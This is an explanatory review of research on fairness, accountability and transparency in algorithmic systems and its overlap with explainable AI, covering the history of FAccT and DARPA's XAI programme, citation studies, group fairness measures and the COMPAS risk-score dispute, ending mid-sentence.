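# Research on fairness, accountability and transparency in algorithmic systems, and its overlap with explainable AI

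## Two research communities and the systems they study

Banks, employers, courts and hospitals use algorithms to make decisions about people, or to advise the staff who make them. Two research communities study this practice. Research on the fairness, accountability and transparency of algorithmic systems (FAT research) examines how such systems affect people and who is responsible for the results. Its main venue is FAccT, an annual conference of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). Researchers in explainable AI (XAI) build and test methods for making a model's behaviour understandable. The two fields overlap enough that some surveys treat them as one, but they began with different concerns and sponsors.

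### A lender that scores applicants

A lender, for example, might have records of 50,000 past loans. Each record holds what the lender knew when the borrower applied (income, existing debts, years in the current job, postcode) and whether the borrower later repaid. A learning algorithm uses these records, called the training data, to fit a rule that predicts from an applicant's details whether they will repay. This rule is called the model.

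The model gives each new applicant a score, here the estimated probability *p* that the applicant will repay. The lender then has to choose an approval threshold, which the training data alone cannot determine. Suppose a repaid loan earns £100 and a default costs £900. The expected profit on an applicant is 100*p* − 900(1 − *p*), which is zero at *p* = 0.9. A lender interested only in profit therefore approves only applicants who score 0.9 or above. A lender that wanted to lend more widely could lower the threshold without changing the model.

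Laws in many countries restrict unequal treatment by race, sex and similar characteristics, which researchers call protected attributes. Our lender may delete them from its records, but other inputs can carry the same information. A postcode, for example, is a proxy variable for ethnicity where ethnic groups live in different districts. Groups may also differ in their base rate, the share of a group that has the outcome the model predicts. If 95% of past borrowers in one group repaid and 90% in another, a model whose scores match the records will give the second group lower scores on average. The records also don't show whether the people the lender refused would have repaid.

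The term "algorithmic system" covers a model together with its data, the organisation that uses it and the people it affects. A loan applicant, for example, deals with more than the model that produces the score. Somebody chose the data and the threshold, a loan officer may or may not have the power to override the score, and the applicant may or may not have anywhere to complain.

### Black boxes, interpretable models and post hoc explanations

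The applicant at 0.89 asks why. If the model is a short scorecard that adds points for income and subtracts points for debts, the loan officer can read the answer from it. If the model is a random forest, which combines the outputs of many decision trees, the lender could print every number in it and still be unable to give a reason. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019), which describes a research programme at the US Department of Defense's research agency, lists random forests and deep neural networks among the methods that perform well but produce opaque models, known as black boxes.

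A system can also be a black box because its maker keeps it secret. The maker of COMPAS, a score for the risk of reoffending that later became the subject of a dispute about racial bias, kept its algorithm as a trade secret. Disclosure would remove this kind of opacity, but it would not make an overly complicated model easier to understand.

*Peeking Inside the Black-Box* (Adadi and Berrada, 2018), a survey of explainable AI, notes that lenders are legally required to give refused borrowers "reason codes", short statements of why they were refused, and that AI-based scoring makes these hard to produce.

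*Critiquing and rethinking at ACM FAT 2020* (Shin, 2020), reporting on a conference tutorial, describes two broad solutions. The lender can build an interpretable model, such as a linear model or a decision tree, that is simple enough for a person to follow its decision rule directly. Or it can keep the black box and add a post hoc explanation, in which a separate method describes the model's behaviour after training. One family of post hoc methods, which Gunning and Aha call model induction, works by experiment. An analyst would slightly alter the refused applicant's income, debts and job history a few thousand times, record the score each time, and fit a simple rule that mimics the black box for similar applicants. The rule might indicate that debts counted most against the applicant.

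An interpretable model lets the applicant see the rule that made the decision, whereas a post hoc explanation gives the applicant a separate account of the model, which may not match it. Researchers call the degree of match "faithfulness".

Interpretability also depends on a model's size. Decision trees are considered an interpretable type of model, but *Reporting on Decision-Making Algorithms and some Related Ethical Questions* (2019) gives the example of a tree with thousands of nodes in hundreds of levels, printed on a poster for the user. It is unlikely that anyone would understand the decision from the poster.

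The usual reason for not always using a small, readable model is accuracy. Gunning and Aha see an inherent tension between performance and explainability, and illustrate it with a graph that has deep learning at one end and decision trees at the other. They call the graph notional, and it plots no measurements. An opinion article on the state of the field, *Why Is the Current XAI Not Meeting the Expectations?*, disputes the trade-off, citing research in which interpretable methods were as accurate as black boxes on tabular data. Loan records are tabular, so if that result holds for a lender's own records, the lender has a much weaker reason to use a black box than a company that classifies photographs.

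### From FAT/ML to FAccT

FAT research took shape around a one-day workshop in Montreal on 12 December 2014, held alongside NIPS (now NeurIPS), a leading machine learning conference. The organisers, Hardt and Barocas, called it *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*, which participants shortened to FAT/ML. Its immediate background was a 90-day review of big data that President Obama had ordered earlier that year. The resulting report warned of unintended discrimination in data-driven decisions and of an "opaque decision-making environment".

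The organisers turned these worries into technical questions, which are still on the NeurIPS site. They asked how a classifier can stay accurate without discriminatory bias, and what would count as a formal definition of fairness. They asked whether a classifier still works once the public knows which signals it relies on, and whether anyone can test an existing classifier for compliance with a policy. They also asked how to design classifiers that are expressive "yet easily interpretable", so the FAT agenda included a concern of XAI from the beginning.

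The data scientist Cathy O'Neil attended the workshop and wrote in her mathbabe post *Fairness, accountability, and transparency in big data models* (2014) that she was excited it had happened at all. When she left her job in 2011 to study these questions, she knew of nobody else concerned with them.

A full conference, called FAT\*, followed on 23 and 24 February 2018 at New York University's law school. Its stated aim was to present work on "the fairness, accountability, and transparency of algorithmic systems" (FAT\*, 2018), and the organisers invited computer scientists, statisticians, social scientists and lawyers. They expected more than 450 people and had accepted 17 papers. In one of the two prize-winning papers, Aditya Menon and Robert Williamson worked out mathematically how much accuracy a classifier loses when it has to satisfy a fairness constraint. In the other, Alexandra Chouldechova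 and colleagues studied a risk model in use at a child protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Foundations and technology companies, including Google and Facebook's research arm, funded the conference.

The conference joined the ACM for its 2019 meeting in Atlanta. The organisers said there that its name would change, and ACM FAT\* reminded authors of this in the next call for papers. Shin reports that by the 2020 meeting in Barcelona, the conference had separate tracks for law and for the social sciences and humanities, and a new set of sessions for criticism of the field itself. A statement of purpose from that period, which the Barcelona university UPF reprinted, lists the risks of algorithmic systems as entrenched bias, weaker accountability and due process, and a growing information gap between the people who produce data and the organisations that hold it. According to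 ACM FAccT, the name changed immediately after the Barcelona meeting. The first conference under the new name took place online in 2021.

The conference struggled to achieve the breadth it had announced. In *Four Years of FAccT*, Laufer, Jain and colleagues (2022) reviewed its output from 2018 to 2021 and concluded that machine learning and quantitative work on fairness had crowded out wider questions of policy and governance. Three of the five researchers had a sustained involvement in the field, and they disclose that they began the study convinced that it needed more variety. Their emphasis therefore calls for some caution, though the complaint was already common within the community.

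### From expert systems to the DARPA programme

The history of XAI goes back further, to the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s. These systems reasoned with handwritten rules, so they could display the rules behind a conclusion. MYCIN, a research prototype for diagnosing blood infections, could list which of its rules had contributed to a diagnosis. Gunning and Aha write that a summary of a system's inner workings was not a sufficient explanation for its users, and that the systems were too brittle for real-world conditions. Researchers of the period also learned that people want to know both how a system works in general and why it did a particular thing, and that the explanation has to suit the user's task.

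Machine learning then replaced hand-written rules with models learned from data, and the trace of reasoning disappeared. DARPA funded work to make AI systems explainable again through its Explainable Artificial Intelligence programme, which it drew up in 2015 and ran from 2017 to 2021, according to XAITK, the site for the programme's software toolkit. In its 2016 call for proposals, DARPA sought new or modified machine learning techniques that, together with good ways of presenting explanations, would let end users "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. For trust to be appropriate, a good explanation should sometimes lower it.

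DARPA had military users in mind, such as an intelligence analyst who must decide which of an algorithm's recommendations to pursue, or an operator who sends an autonomous vehicle on a mission. Eleven teams built techniques along three lines: neural networks redesigned to learn more explainable features, interpretable models, and model induction from black boxes. Another team studied the psychology of explanation. Gunning and Aha insist that explainability must be judged by whether explanations help people, not by an automatic measure. The planned experiments therefore compared users who received full, partial or no explanations, and included a control group that used a conventional system. The measures included users' satisfaction, how well they predicted the system's behavior and did the task, and whether they trusted the system when they should.

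After four years of the programme, one of its teams, Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021), put at the top of their list of lessons that an explanation has to fit its particular scenario very closely. This is in some tension with DARPA's plan to finish with a general toolkit. A library of modules can supply parts, but this evidence suggests that somebody still has to design the explanation for each use. In a June 2026 document on research challenges, DARPA (2026) judges that many current methods give only correlational insight, of the form "this feature mattered", which offers little help with accountability or debugging. It now wants methods that identify which internal mechanisms cause a decision.

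### Two questions about one refusal

FAT researchers start by asking what a system does to people and who answers for it, while XAI researchers start by asking why a model gave a particular output. For the lender, an FAT researcher would compare approvals across groups, ask whether the model should use postcodes at all, and find out who has the authority to reverse a refusal. An XAI researcher would try to establish which inputs produced the 0.89. Neither answer replaces the other. A perfectly faithful explanation might show that the applicant's postcode lowered the score, but it would not settle whether the lender may use postcodes. The applicant also could not learn the reason for this refusal from a table of approval rates by group.

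The audiences also differ. DARPA's end user is someone who relies on the system's advice, which at the lender means the loan officer. A July 2021 presentation on XAI at the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, distinguished the needs of developers, end users, and policymakers or regulators, groups that don't include the refused applicant.

Even so, surveys have often grouped the two communities together. Adadi and Berrada, who reviewed 381 papers, named FAT\* academics and DARPA-funded researchers as two of the most prominent groups in XAI. They wrote that the academics were interested in explainability and fairness in systems with social and commercial impact, and the DARPA researchers in explaining pattern recognition for security applications. Their description of these interests is reasonable, but their details about the FAT\* conference are unreliable. They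 describe the February 2018 meeting as the fifth annual event, with more than 70 papers, whereas the organisers announced it as the first conference, with 17 papers. They may have counted the earlier workshops.

Adadi and Berrada treat FAT research as a branch of XAI. The 2014 workshop did the reverse, listing interpretable classifiers as one topic among several. XAI authors tend to agree with Adadi and Berrada. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a literature review for the DARPA programme, places fairness and accountability under the ethical aspects of explainable systems, and *Explaining Explanations* (2018) gives algorithmic fairness as a reason for wanting explanations. The idea persists in Stumpf, Teso and Daly's summary of a 2025 research seminar, which says that explanations promote accountability by letting users verify that decisions rest on valid, unbiased data. Whether explanations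 let users do that is an empirical question.

### "Explainable", "interpretable" and "transparent"

Researchers in both communities use these three words inconsistently. Some treat "explainable" and "interpretable" as synonyms, while others keep "interpretable" for models that people can read directly and "explainable" for models that come with a post hoc explanation. DARPA chose "explainable" over "interpretable", "comprehensible" and "transparent" to signal its interest in the psychology of explanation, but its programme also funded interpretable models. Adadi and Berrada found none of the variants specific enough to formalise, since each depends on the user's expertise and preferences. A later survey, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2024), still reports no consensus and finds that researchers rely heavily on their own terms. FAccT members told Laufer and colleagues that their field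 also needed a more standard vocabulary.

From here on, "interpretable" describes only a model whose decision rule a person can follow directly. "Post hoc explanation" means an account that a separate method produces after training, and "explainable" appears only in the name of the field. "Transparency" means what an organisation discloses about its data, its model and its use of them. A model can be interpretable without any transparency, as when a lender keeps a twelve-line scorecard secret. If the lender instead used a large neural network and published every weight, it would be transparent about its model, but nobody could interpret the model.

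## How much the two communities share, measured from their papers

Adadi and Berrada grouped FAT academics with XAI researchers from their own reading. Other researchers have tried to measure the connection using citations between papers and the papers' topics. Their results suggest that, at least up to 2020, the two communities knew of each other's work but built on it fairly little.

### A citation map from 2018

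In *Trends and Trajectories for Explainable, Accountable and Intelligible Systems*, Abdul, Vermeulen and colleagues (2018) mapped the research on explaining systems to people. They worked in human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers. They presented the map in April 2018, two months after the first FAT\* conference, so it covers research from before that conference could have had much influence.

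The study began with 104 papers already known to be relevant and 261 found by searching a database for words such as "interpretable", "black box" and "counterfactuals". Removing the irrelevant ones left 289 core papers. The study then used Google Scholar to collect 12,412 papers that cited the core ones.

A layout program drew each paper as a dot and pulled two core papers closer together the more often later papers cited both. For example, if 40 papers on credit scoring each cited the same fairness paper and the same method for explaining classifiers, those two would end up near each other. The researchers picked out 28 clusters by eye, then checked them with an algorithm, which gave largely the same ones.

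Recommender systems, intelligent agents and context-aware systems (devices that respond to their surroundings) were close together on the map. But recent work on algorithmic fairness and on interpretable classifiers was "mostly developing independently", which could mean independently of each other or of older research on explanation. The rest of the paper supports the second reading at least as well as the first. Abdul and colleagues found few links between interpretable machine learning and earlier work on expert systems. When they divided the map into four regions of neighbouring clusters, fairness and interpretable machine learning fell into the same region.

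Abdul and colleagues identified each region's subjects with a topic model, a statistical method that finds sets of words that tend to occur in the same documents. They had abstracts for only 6,597 citing papers, about half, because many papers were not freely available and they used only English texts. The main FAT topics were problems: discrimination, ethics, law, privacy and journalistic transparency. The interpretability topics were mainly techniques, such as Bayesian rules and explanations for deep learning. They concluded that societal issues drove FAT research, while researchers in interpretable machine learning were mainly interested in developing methods. FAT researchers wrote about applications in courts, policy and journalism, while interpretability researchers usually wrote about medicine or finance.

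Both groups tested their work mainly on commonly available datasets, whereas researchers on recommender systems and smart devices strongly emphasized tests with real users. XAI seems to have changed little since. *Position* (2026) found that 77% of 617 XAI papers at three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024 proposed new methods. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) searched the literature and found human evaluations in only 128 of 18,254 papers, although the search would have missed papers that described their user studies in unusual words.

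### Individual trust and public accountability

Abdul and colleagues also found that researchers in interpretable machine learning and intelligent systems wanted explanations to help a single user trust a system, while FAT researchers wanted them to make systems accountable to society. Abdul and colleagues saw demand shifting from user trust to accountability, and advised designers to draw on social science as well as psychology and usability research.

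A lender's loan officer deciding whether to rely on a score of 0.89 might need only a good explanation of that score. A regulator who suspects the lender of discrimination needs the records of thousands of decisions and the power to demand changes. An explanation designed for the loan officer would provide very little of this. It could even hinder the regulator if plausible explanations persuaded refused applicants, one by one, not to complain.

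The contrast is somewhat oversimplified. DARPA wanted appropriate trust rather than just more trust, and FAT researchers also care about what happens to individual applicants.

### What FAccT published from 2018 to 2021

Laufer and colleagues studied the FAT literature in more detail. They downloaded 224 FAccT papers, 186 full-length and 38 extended abstracts, and labelled them by hand for topic, research design, application and dataset. They took most of the topic labels from the conference's calls for papers, tested them on a fifth of the papers, and then added one for long-term impact. A paper could have several labels.

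Fairness was a topic of 69% of the papers, transparency of 26%, accountability of 26% and long-term impact of 17%. Most of the fairness papers dealt with unequal outcomes between groups, and few with fair procedures. Explainability was the most common subtopic of transparency, but only about 58 papers dealt with transparency, so at most about a quarter of the papers FAccT published in those years can have covered explainability. Laufer and colleagues classed 61% of the papers as science and engineering, 30% as humanities, social sciences or arts, and 10% as law, with some papers in more than one class.

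The labels also confirm that FAT researchers relied on a few common datasets. Of the 75 papers that used an existing dataset, 18.7% used Adult Income, which comes from a US national survey, 17.3% used the COMPAS data on reoffending, and 10.7% used German Credit, a set of 1,000 records released in 1994. Only 23 of the 224 papers used original empirical data.

Laufer and colleagues also emailed a questionnaire to 918 authors, reviewers and organisers, and 60 (6.5%) replied. On a five-point scale, respondents gave FAccT 3.95 for exposing its members to ideas from other disciplines, but 3.11 for the effect of this mixture on peer review. They rated work on developing algorithms highly for intellectual merit, but lower for wider impact and future priority. The respondents were volunteers, three-quarters had a scientific or technical background, and none described themselves as conservative, so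 they may not be typical of the other 858 people contacted.

Dudy, Simson and Long (2026), in *Taking Stock at FAccT*, ran an online poll in 2025 in which 128 people voted on 59 statements about the conference and its future. That is about 6.5% of the membership of FAccT's general Slack channel. Like earlier researchers, Dudy and colleagues say they cannot assess how well their participants represent the community.

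### How to read a citation map

Laufer and colleagues also mapped the citations among the FAccT papers, every paper they cited and every paper that cited them. An algorithm divided this network into communities by maximising modularity, which is the share of citations that stay within communities minus the share expected by chance. If 80% of citations stayed within communities and 30% were expected to by chance, the modularity would be 0.5. The expected number of citations from paper A to paper B is the number of papers A cites times the number of papers that cite B, divided by the total number of citations in the network. A citation of a rarely cited paper is therefore stronger evidence of a shared subject than a citation of a widely cited one.

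The explainability community was about as large as the one for fairness and machine learning, but its links to the other communities were weaker. In its most-cited paper, *"Why Should I Trust You?"*, Ribeiro and colleagues introduced a method for explaining any classifier. They presented it at a data mining conference in 2016, so the community includes XAI work from outside FAccT. The community is evidence of some exchange between the fields, but its size doesn't mean that FAccT published as much on explainability as on fairness. The citation data were also incomplete, since one source had no papers from 2021 and the other omitted many citations, although Laufer and colleagues got very similar results from both.

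Differences between this map and the one from 2018 are not good evidence of a trend, because the two have different starting points. Abdul and colleagues started from papers on explanation and did not use "fairness" or "accountability" as search terms, so their map would have missed most fairness research unrelated to explanation. Laufer and colleagues started from FAccT, so their map leaves out all XAI work without a citation link to the conference.

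Citations are also ambiguous, because an author may cite a paper to build on it, attack it, or only show awareness of it. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), a study of two other neighbouring communities, uses co-authorship instead, partly because citations are a noisy signal of how researchers receive each other's ideas. Co-authorship is better evidence of collaboration, but it misses researchers who read each other's work closely and never write together.

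Researchers who don't cite each other may still share a concern. If one finds that postcodes widen the gap in a lender's approval rates, and another finds that postcodes lower individual scores, they are working on the same problem even if neither has heard of the other. A citation map can show whether researchers use each other's work, but identifying shared concerns requires reading the papers.

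Shared vocabulary doesn't establish how much the two communities have in common, because a paper can use a term without studying it. In *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025) found the word "trustworthiness" in 241 papers from FAccT and a similar conference, AIES, but only 43 of those papers contributed to understanding it or seriously engaged with it.

### The conference in 2026

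The figures from Laufer and colleagues are now history, since FAccT has grown a great deal. According to FAccT (2026), the conference received a record 985 submissions that year, 21% more than in 2025, and accepted 325 of them. This is more papers in one year than Laufer and colleagues had for four. The authors of each paper chose one of six focus areas as its primary area:

| Primary focus area | Accepted papers | Share |
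|---|---|---|
| Evaluations and evaluation practices | 115 | 35% |
| Experiences and interactions | 78 | 24% |
| Power and practice | 40 | 12% |
| System development and deployment | 32 | 10% |
| Law and policy | 30 | 9% |
| Normative foundations and implications | 30 | 9% |

These shares can't be compared with the earlier ones. Laufer and colleagues labelled papers by subject and allowed several labels each, whereas the 2026 areas mostly describe a kind of work, and each paper is counted once. A study of whether a hiring model disadvantages women would have been labelled as fairness under the old scheme but could well be counted as evaluation now. The table has no row for fairness, so it can't be used to judge whether interest in fairness has fallen.

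Even the 2025 and 2026 figures are hard to compare. In 2025, authors could select several areas, and more than half of the submissions included evaluation, which made the label "somewhat uninformative" according to FAccT (2025). The 2026 submission instructions asked for a primary and a secondary area (FAccT, 2025). This change alone could explain the drop from over half to 35%. The 2025 figure also covers submissions, while the 2026 figure covers accepted papers.

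The table has no row for explainability either, so it gives no share for XAI, though FAccT's *List of accepted papers* for 2024 does include a paper on the subject, by Benjamin Fresz and colleagues, about metrics for judging explanations of image classifiers. That paper would now probably count under evaluation.

The closest recent count comes from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which used keywords to identify 1,521 papers on responsible AI across six conferences in 2025, including FAccT, AIES and NeurIPS. Of these, 462 concerned fairness and bias and 405 concerned transparency and explainability, both up 13 or 14% in a year. Security and safety accounted for 641 and privacy for 248. The four counts add up to 1,756, only 235 more than the number of papers. If every paper belongs to at least one of the four subjects, at most about 15% belong to more than one, so papers on both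 fairness and explainability must be a small minority. However, the keywords are imprecise, and picked up only 67% of the papers at FAccT, a conference devoted to responsible AI.

### Who publishes, and whom they study

Fairness research comes disproportionately from the United States. In *Whose fairness?*, Shrestha, Gautam and colleagues (2026) collected 692 papers on AI bias from several databases and the FAccT proceedings. Of these, 48.7% had a first author in the United States. For general work on fairness and reducing bias, the US share was 58.3% and China's was 1.3%. China's share was much larger for work on bias in language models, at 17.2%. Shrestha and colleagues worry most about the general work, because researchers in medicine and other fields take their definitions and benchmarks from it. Citations are also very unequal, with a median of 9 per paper and an average of 93.5, so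 a small number of papers has most of the influence.

Stanford HAI's figures are quite different. At the six conferences it covers, China had 812 papers on responsible AI in 2025 and the United States had 394. In 2024, the United States led by 788 to 322. A swing this large makes any single year's ranking weak evidence about which country leads the field. The counts also include papers on security and privacy, and most of the six are general AI conferences.

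The people studied in FAccT papers are even less varied than the authors. *WEIRD FAccTs* (Septiandri, Constantinides and colleagues, 2023) examined the 416 papers that FAccT published from 2018 to 2022. Of these, 128 used data about people whose country could be established. In 84% of the 128, all the people came from Western countries, and in 63% they all came from the United States. Only 7% studied exclusively non-Western people. At CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction, 76% of comparable papers studied exclusively Western people.

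Reused datasets account for much of this. Ninety of the 128 papers relied entirely on existing datasets, and Adult Income, COMPAS and German Credit were again the most popular. Germany came second to the United States in the number of papers, mainly because 13 papers used German Credit. Septiandri and colleagues recommend that researchers collect data from under-represented populations themselves. The 35 papers whose authors collected their own data, for example through interviews or surveys, were slightly less Western than the others, but with so few papers the difference was not statistically significant.

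## Fairness as a measurable property, and why the measures conflict

Most early FAccT papers were about fairness, and most of those compared outcomes between groups. *I think this is fair* (Luo, Nakao and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of proposed measures for such comparisons at 109, with more than 20 in wide use. Much of the disagreement concerns only a few of them, because a system can satisfy all of those few only in special cases.

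### Measures of group fairness

Group fairness means that some statistic, such as the approval rate, is equal across groups. For the lender, let *A* be an applicant's group, with *Y* = 1 if the applicant would repay and *Ŷ* = 1 if the lender approves the applicant. Then P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) is the approval rate for group a.

Demographic parity requires this share to be the same in each group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b)

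*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) raises two objections to demographic parity. First, a lender could satisfy it by choosing carefully in one group and almost at random in the other, as long as it approved the same percentage of each. This could easily happen if the lender had few records for one group. Second, demographic parity rules out perfect decisions when base rates differ. In the earlier example, 95% of one group and 90% of the other repaid, so a lender with perfect foresight would approve those percentages and violate demographic parity.

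Their alternative, equalised odds, compares only people with the same outcome:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = b), for y = 0 and y = 1

Equalised odds requires a lender to approve the same share of each group among applicants who would repay, and the same share of each group among those who would default. A looser version, equal opportunity, covers only the applicants who would repay. A perfect predictor satisfies both. Hardt and colleagues argue that equalised odds gives the lender more reason to collect better data, because the lender bears more of the cost when its model is poor at recognising good borrowers in one group.

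Predictive parity starts from the decision instead of the outcome. Among the applicants the lender approves, the same share of each group must repay:

P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = b)

Calibration makes a similar demand of the score *S*:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = b), for every score s

Calibration requires that applicants who score 0.9 repay equally often whichever group they belong to. Chouldechova (2017) points out in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that a calibrated score can still fail predictive parity. If most approved applicants in one group score 0.99 and most in the other score 0.91, approved applicants in the second group will default more often even though every score is accurate.

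Auditors rarely insist on exact equality. Luo and colleagues describe two common tolerances: one group's approval rate must be at least 80% of the other's, or the two rates may differ by up to 10 percentage points. Fixed tolerances work badly for small groups. If a subgroup contains only 25 people who would repay, one more refusal among them lowers their approval rate by four percentage points. In *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, Ferrara (2026) therefore recommends statistical tests that account for each group's size and can give an inconclusive result when there are too few people.

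### Similar people and fair procedures

A system can satisfy a group measure and still treat particular people arbitrarily. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, proposed individual fairness, the principle that similar people should receive similar treatment. They assume a metric *d*(x, y) that gives the difference between two people, for the task at hand, on a scale from 0 to 1. The system *M* assigns each person a probability of each outcome, and must satisfy

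D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

where *D* is the distance between the two sets of probabilities. For a loan, *D* can be the difference in the chance of approval. Suppose the distance between applicants who score 0.89 and 0.90 is 0.01. Their chances of a loan may then differ by at most one percentage point, whereas the lender's threshold gives one of them no chance and the other a certain approval. To satisfy the condition, the lender would have to decide some cases partly by lottery, or treat everyone the same.

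Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that finding the metric is one of the most challenging parts of their framework. They suggest that a regulator might impose one or a civil rights organisation might propose one, and that it should be public and open to revision. But people who agree on the principle can still disagree about whether a career break makes two applicants different. Individual fairness also does not guarantee group fairness. Dwork and colleagues prove that it produces demographic parity only if the metric places the two groups, taken as a whole, close together.

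Procedural fairness concerns how a decision is made. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of firing an employee, which is illegal if the reason is the person's race but can be legal for another reason, although the outcome is the same. In US employment law, the 80% rule is also only the first step of a procedure. The employer can respond that its test is job-related and necessary, and the plaintiff can then try to show that the employer refused an equally effective, less discriminatory alternative.

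Equal outcomes can hide unequal treatment. A lender's model might penalise women more than men for career breaks but reward them more for savings, so the effects cancel out and approval rates match. Ferrara proposes to detect such cases by comparing feature attributions between groups.

### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known argument about these measures concerns the COMPAS risk score, which Broward County in Florida used mainly to decide whether to release defendants before trial. The news organisation ProPublica obtained two years of scores through a public records request and matched them to later criminal records, counting a new arrest within two years as reoffending.

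COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and ProPublica treated a score of 5 or more, which the vendor labels medium or high, as "higher risk". The figures below come from ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, published in May 2016:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| New arrest within two years (base rate) | 1,901 of 3,696 (51%) | 966 of 2,454 (39%) |
| Higher-risk label among those with no new arrest (false positive rate) | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
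| Low-risk label among those with a new arrest (false negative rate) | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| New arrest among those with a higher-risk label (positive predictive value) | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

ProPublica concluded from the error rates that the score was biased against black defendants. Among people with no new arrest, black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have the higher-risk label. The vendor, Northpointe, replied that COMPAS satisfied predictive parity, and the last row shows that it roughly did. Chouldechova reports that Flores and colleagues, who also criticized ProPublica's analysis, found the score well calibrated.

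Both calculations are correct. ProPublica took the defendants who had no new arrest and calculated what share had the higher-risk label. Northpointe took those with the label and calculated what share had a new arrest. A defendant who is not arrested again has reason to care about ProPublica's figure, and a judge who wants to know what a label means has reason to care about Northpointe's.

Chouldechova also found a large gap in error rates at the higher cut-off that some critics preferred to ProPublica's. She then checked whether criminal history accounted for the gap. Among people with no new arrest, the odds of a higher-risk label were 2.6 times as high for black defendants as for white ones. After she adjusted for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge, they were still 1.72 times as high.

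*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) reports a more serious error in how ProPublica built its two-year dataset, one that raised the overall rate of new arrests from 36.2% to 45.1%. The inflated rate distorts the positive predictive values but barely affects the error rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds. The problem matters more for researchers who use the dataset as a benchmark, since they may have reused its inflated base rates.

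### Why unequal base rates force a choice

Chouldechova showed that the two findings are connected. Let *p* be a group's base rate, and let FPR, FNR and PPV stand for the false positive rate, false negative rate and positive predictive value. In a group of *N* people, *pN* reoffend, and the tool flags (1 − FNR)*pN* of them. These correct flags make up a share PPV of all flags, so there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false flags for each correct one. Dividing the number of false flags by the (1 − *p*)*N* people who do not reoffend gives

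FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates have to differ. Take two groups of 1,000 people, with base rates of 50% and 30%, and a tool with a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4 in both:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffenders the tool flags (60%) | 300 | 180 |
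| Total flags, if 60% are correct | 500 | 300 |
| False flags | 200 | 120 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 40% | about 17% |

Flagged people are equally likely to reoffend in both groups, and the tool flags the same share of reoffenders in each. But someone in group A who will not reoffend is more than twice as likely to be flagged as someone in group B who will not reoffend. This can happen even if the tool does not use group membership.

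The gap in false positive rates depends on how far apart the base rates are. If the base rates were 50% and 48%, the false positive rates would be 40% and about 37%. In Broward County, the difference in base rates would by itself make the false positive rate for black defendants about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants. The actual ratio was 1.9, mainly because COMPAS also flagged a larger share of black reoffenders than of white reoffenders.

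*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proved a related result for scores without a threshold. It considers three conditions. The score must be calibrated within each group, in the strict sense that 30% of people who score 0.3 have the outcome. The average score among people who have the outcome must be the same in both groups, and so must the average among people who don't.

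The conflict follows in a few lines. Strict calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate *p*. If reoffenders have an average score of *x* and everyone else an average of *y*, then *px* + (1 − *p*)*y* = *p*, which rearranges to

y = p/(1 − p) × (1 − x)

A risk score is calibrated if, for example, 70% of the people given a score of 0.7 turn out to have the predicted outcome. If a score is calibrated in two groups with different base rates, and people who have the outcome get the same average score in both groups, then people who don't have it can also get the same average score in both only if the score predicts every case perfectly, giving 1 to everyone who has the outcome and 0 to everyone else. With base rates of 50% and 30%, and an average score of 0.6 for people who have the outcome, the average for people who don't is 0.4 in the first group and about 0.17 in the second.

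A score can meet all three conditions only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. With equal base rates, even a useless score that gives everyone the average risk will pass. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that a score can come close to meeting all three only if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. The result doesn't depend on how the scores are produced, so it applies to a judge's own estimates as much as to software. Chouldechova's identity has one further exception, which is a tool that flags only people who are certain to reoffend. Such a tool has no false positives in any group, however many reoffenders it misses.

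### Three replies

Kleinberg and colleagues do not recommend any of the measures over the others. One common response is to choose a measure according to the harm each kind of error does. Selbst and colleagues compare hiring with criminal justice. If a program screens CVs, a false negative rejects a good candidate, while a false positive means the employer holds an extra interview. In a criminal court, a false positive can keep someone in jail, so equal false positive rates may matter most.

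Every option in the worked example has a drawback. To lower group A's false positive rate to 17% while keeping the PPV at 0.6, the tool would have to miss 74% of group A's reoffenders instead of 40%. The court could instead accept error rates of 40% for both groups, but then only 39% of flagged people in group B would reoffend, compared with 60% in group A. Chouldechova thinks giving up equal predictive values may be the best option in at least some cases, because a small difference in predictive values leaves much more room to balance the error rates.

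The people affected by a model might not choose fairness measures the way experts do. Luo and colleagues asked 26 people without AI expertise to assess a credit-scoring model by choosing which characteristics to protect, which measure to use for each, and how much inequality to accept. The participants wanted to protect many characteristics that the law does not, chose different measures for different characteristics, and set stricter limits than experts usually do. Some preferred to design their own measures. The sample is too small to establish what the public wants, but the study suggests that using one measure for every characteristic, as experts often do, leaves out distinctions that matter to people.

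Another reply is to change what follows from the score. Chouldechova considers a simple rule under which people with a higher-risk label receive a longer sentence. Among people who do not reoffend, the average difference in sentence between the groups is

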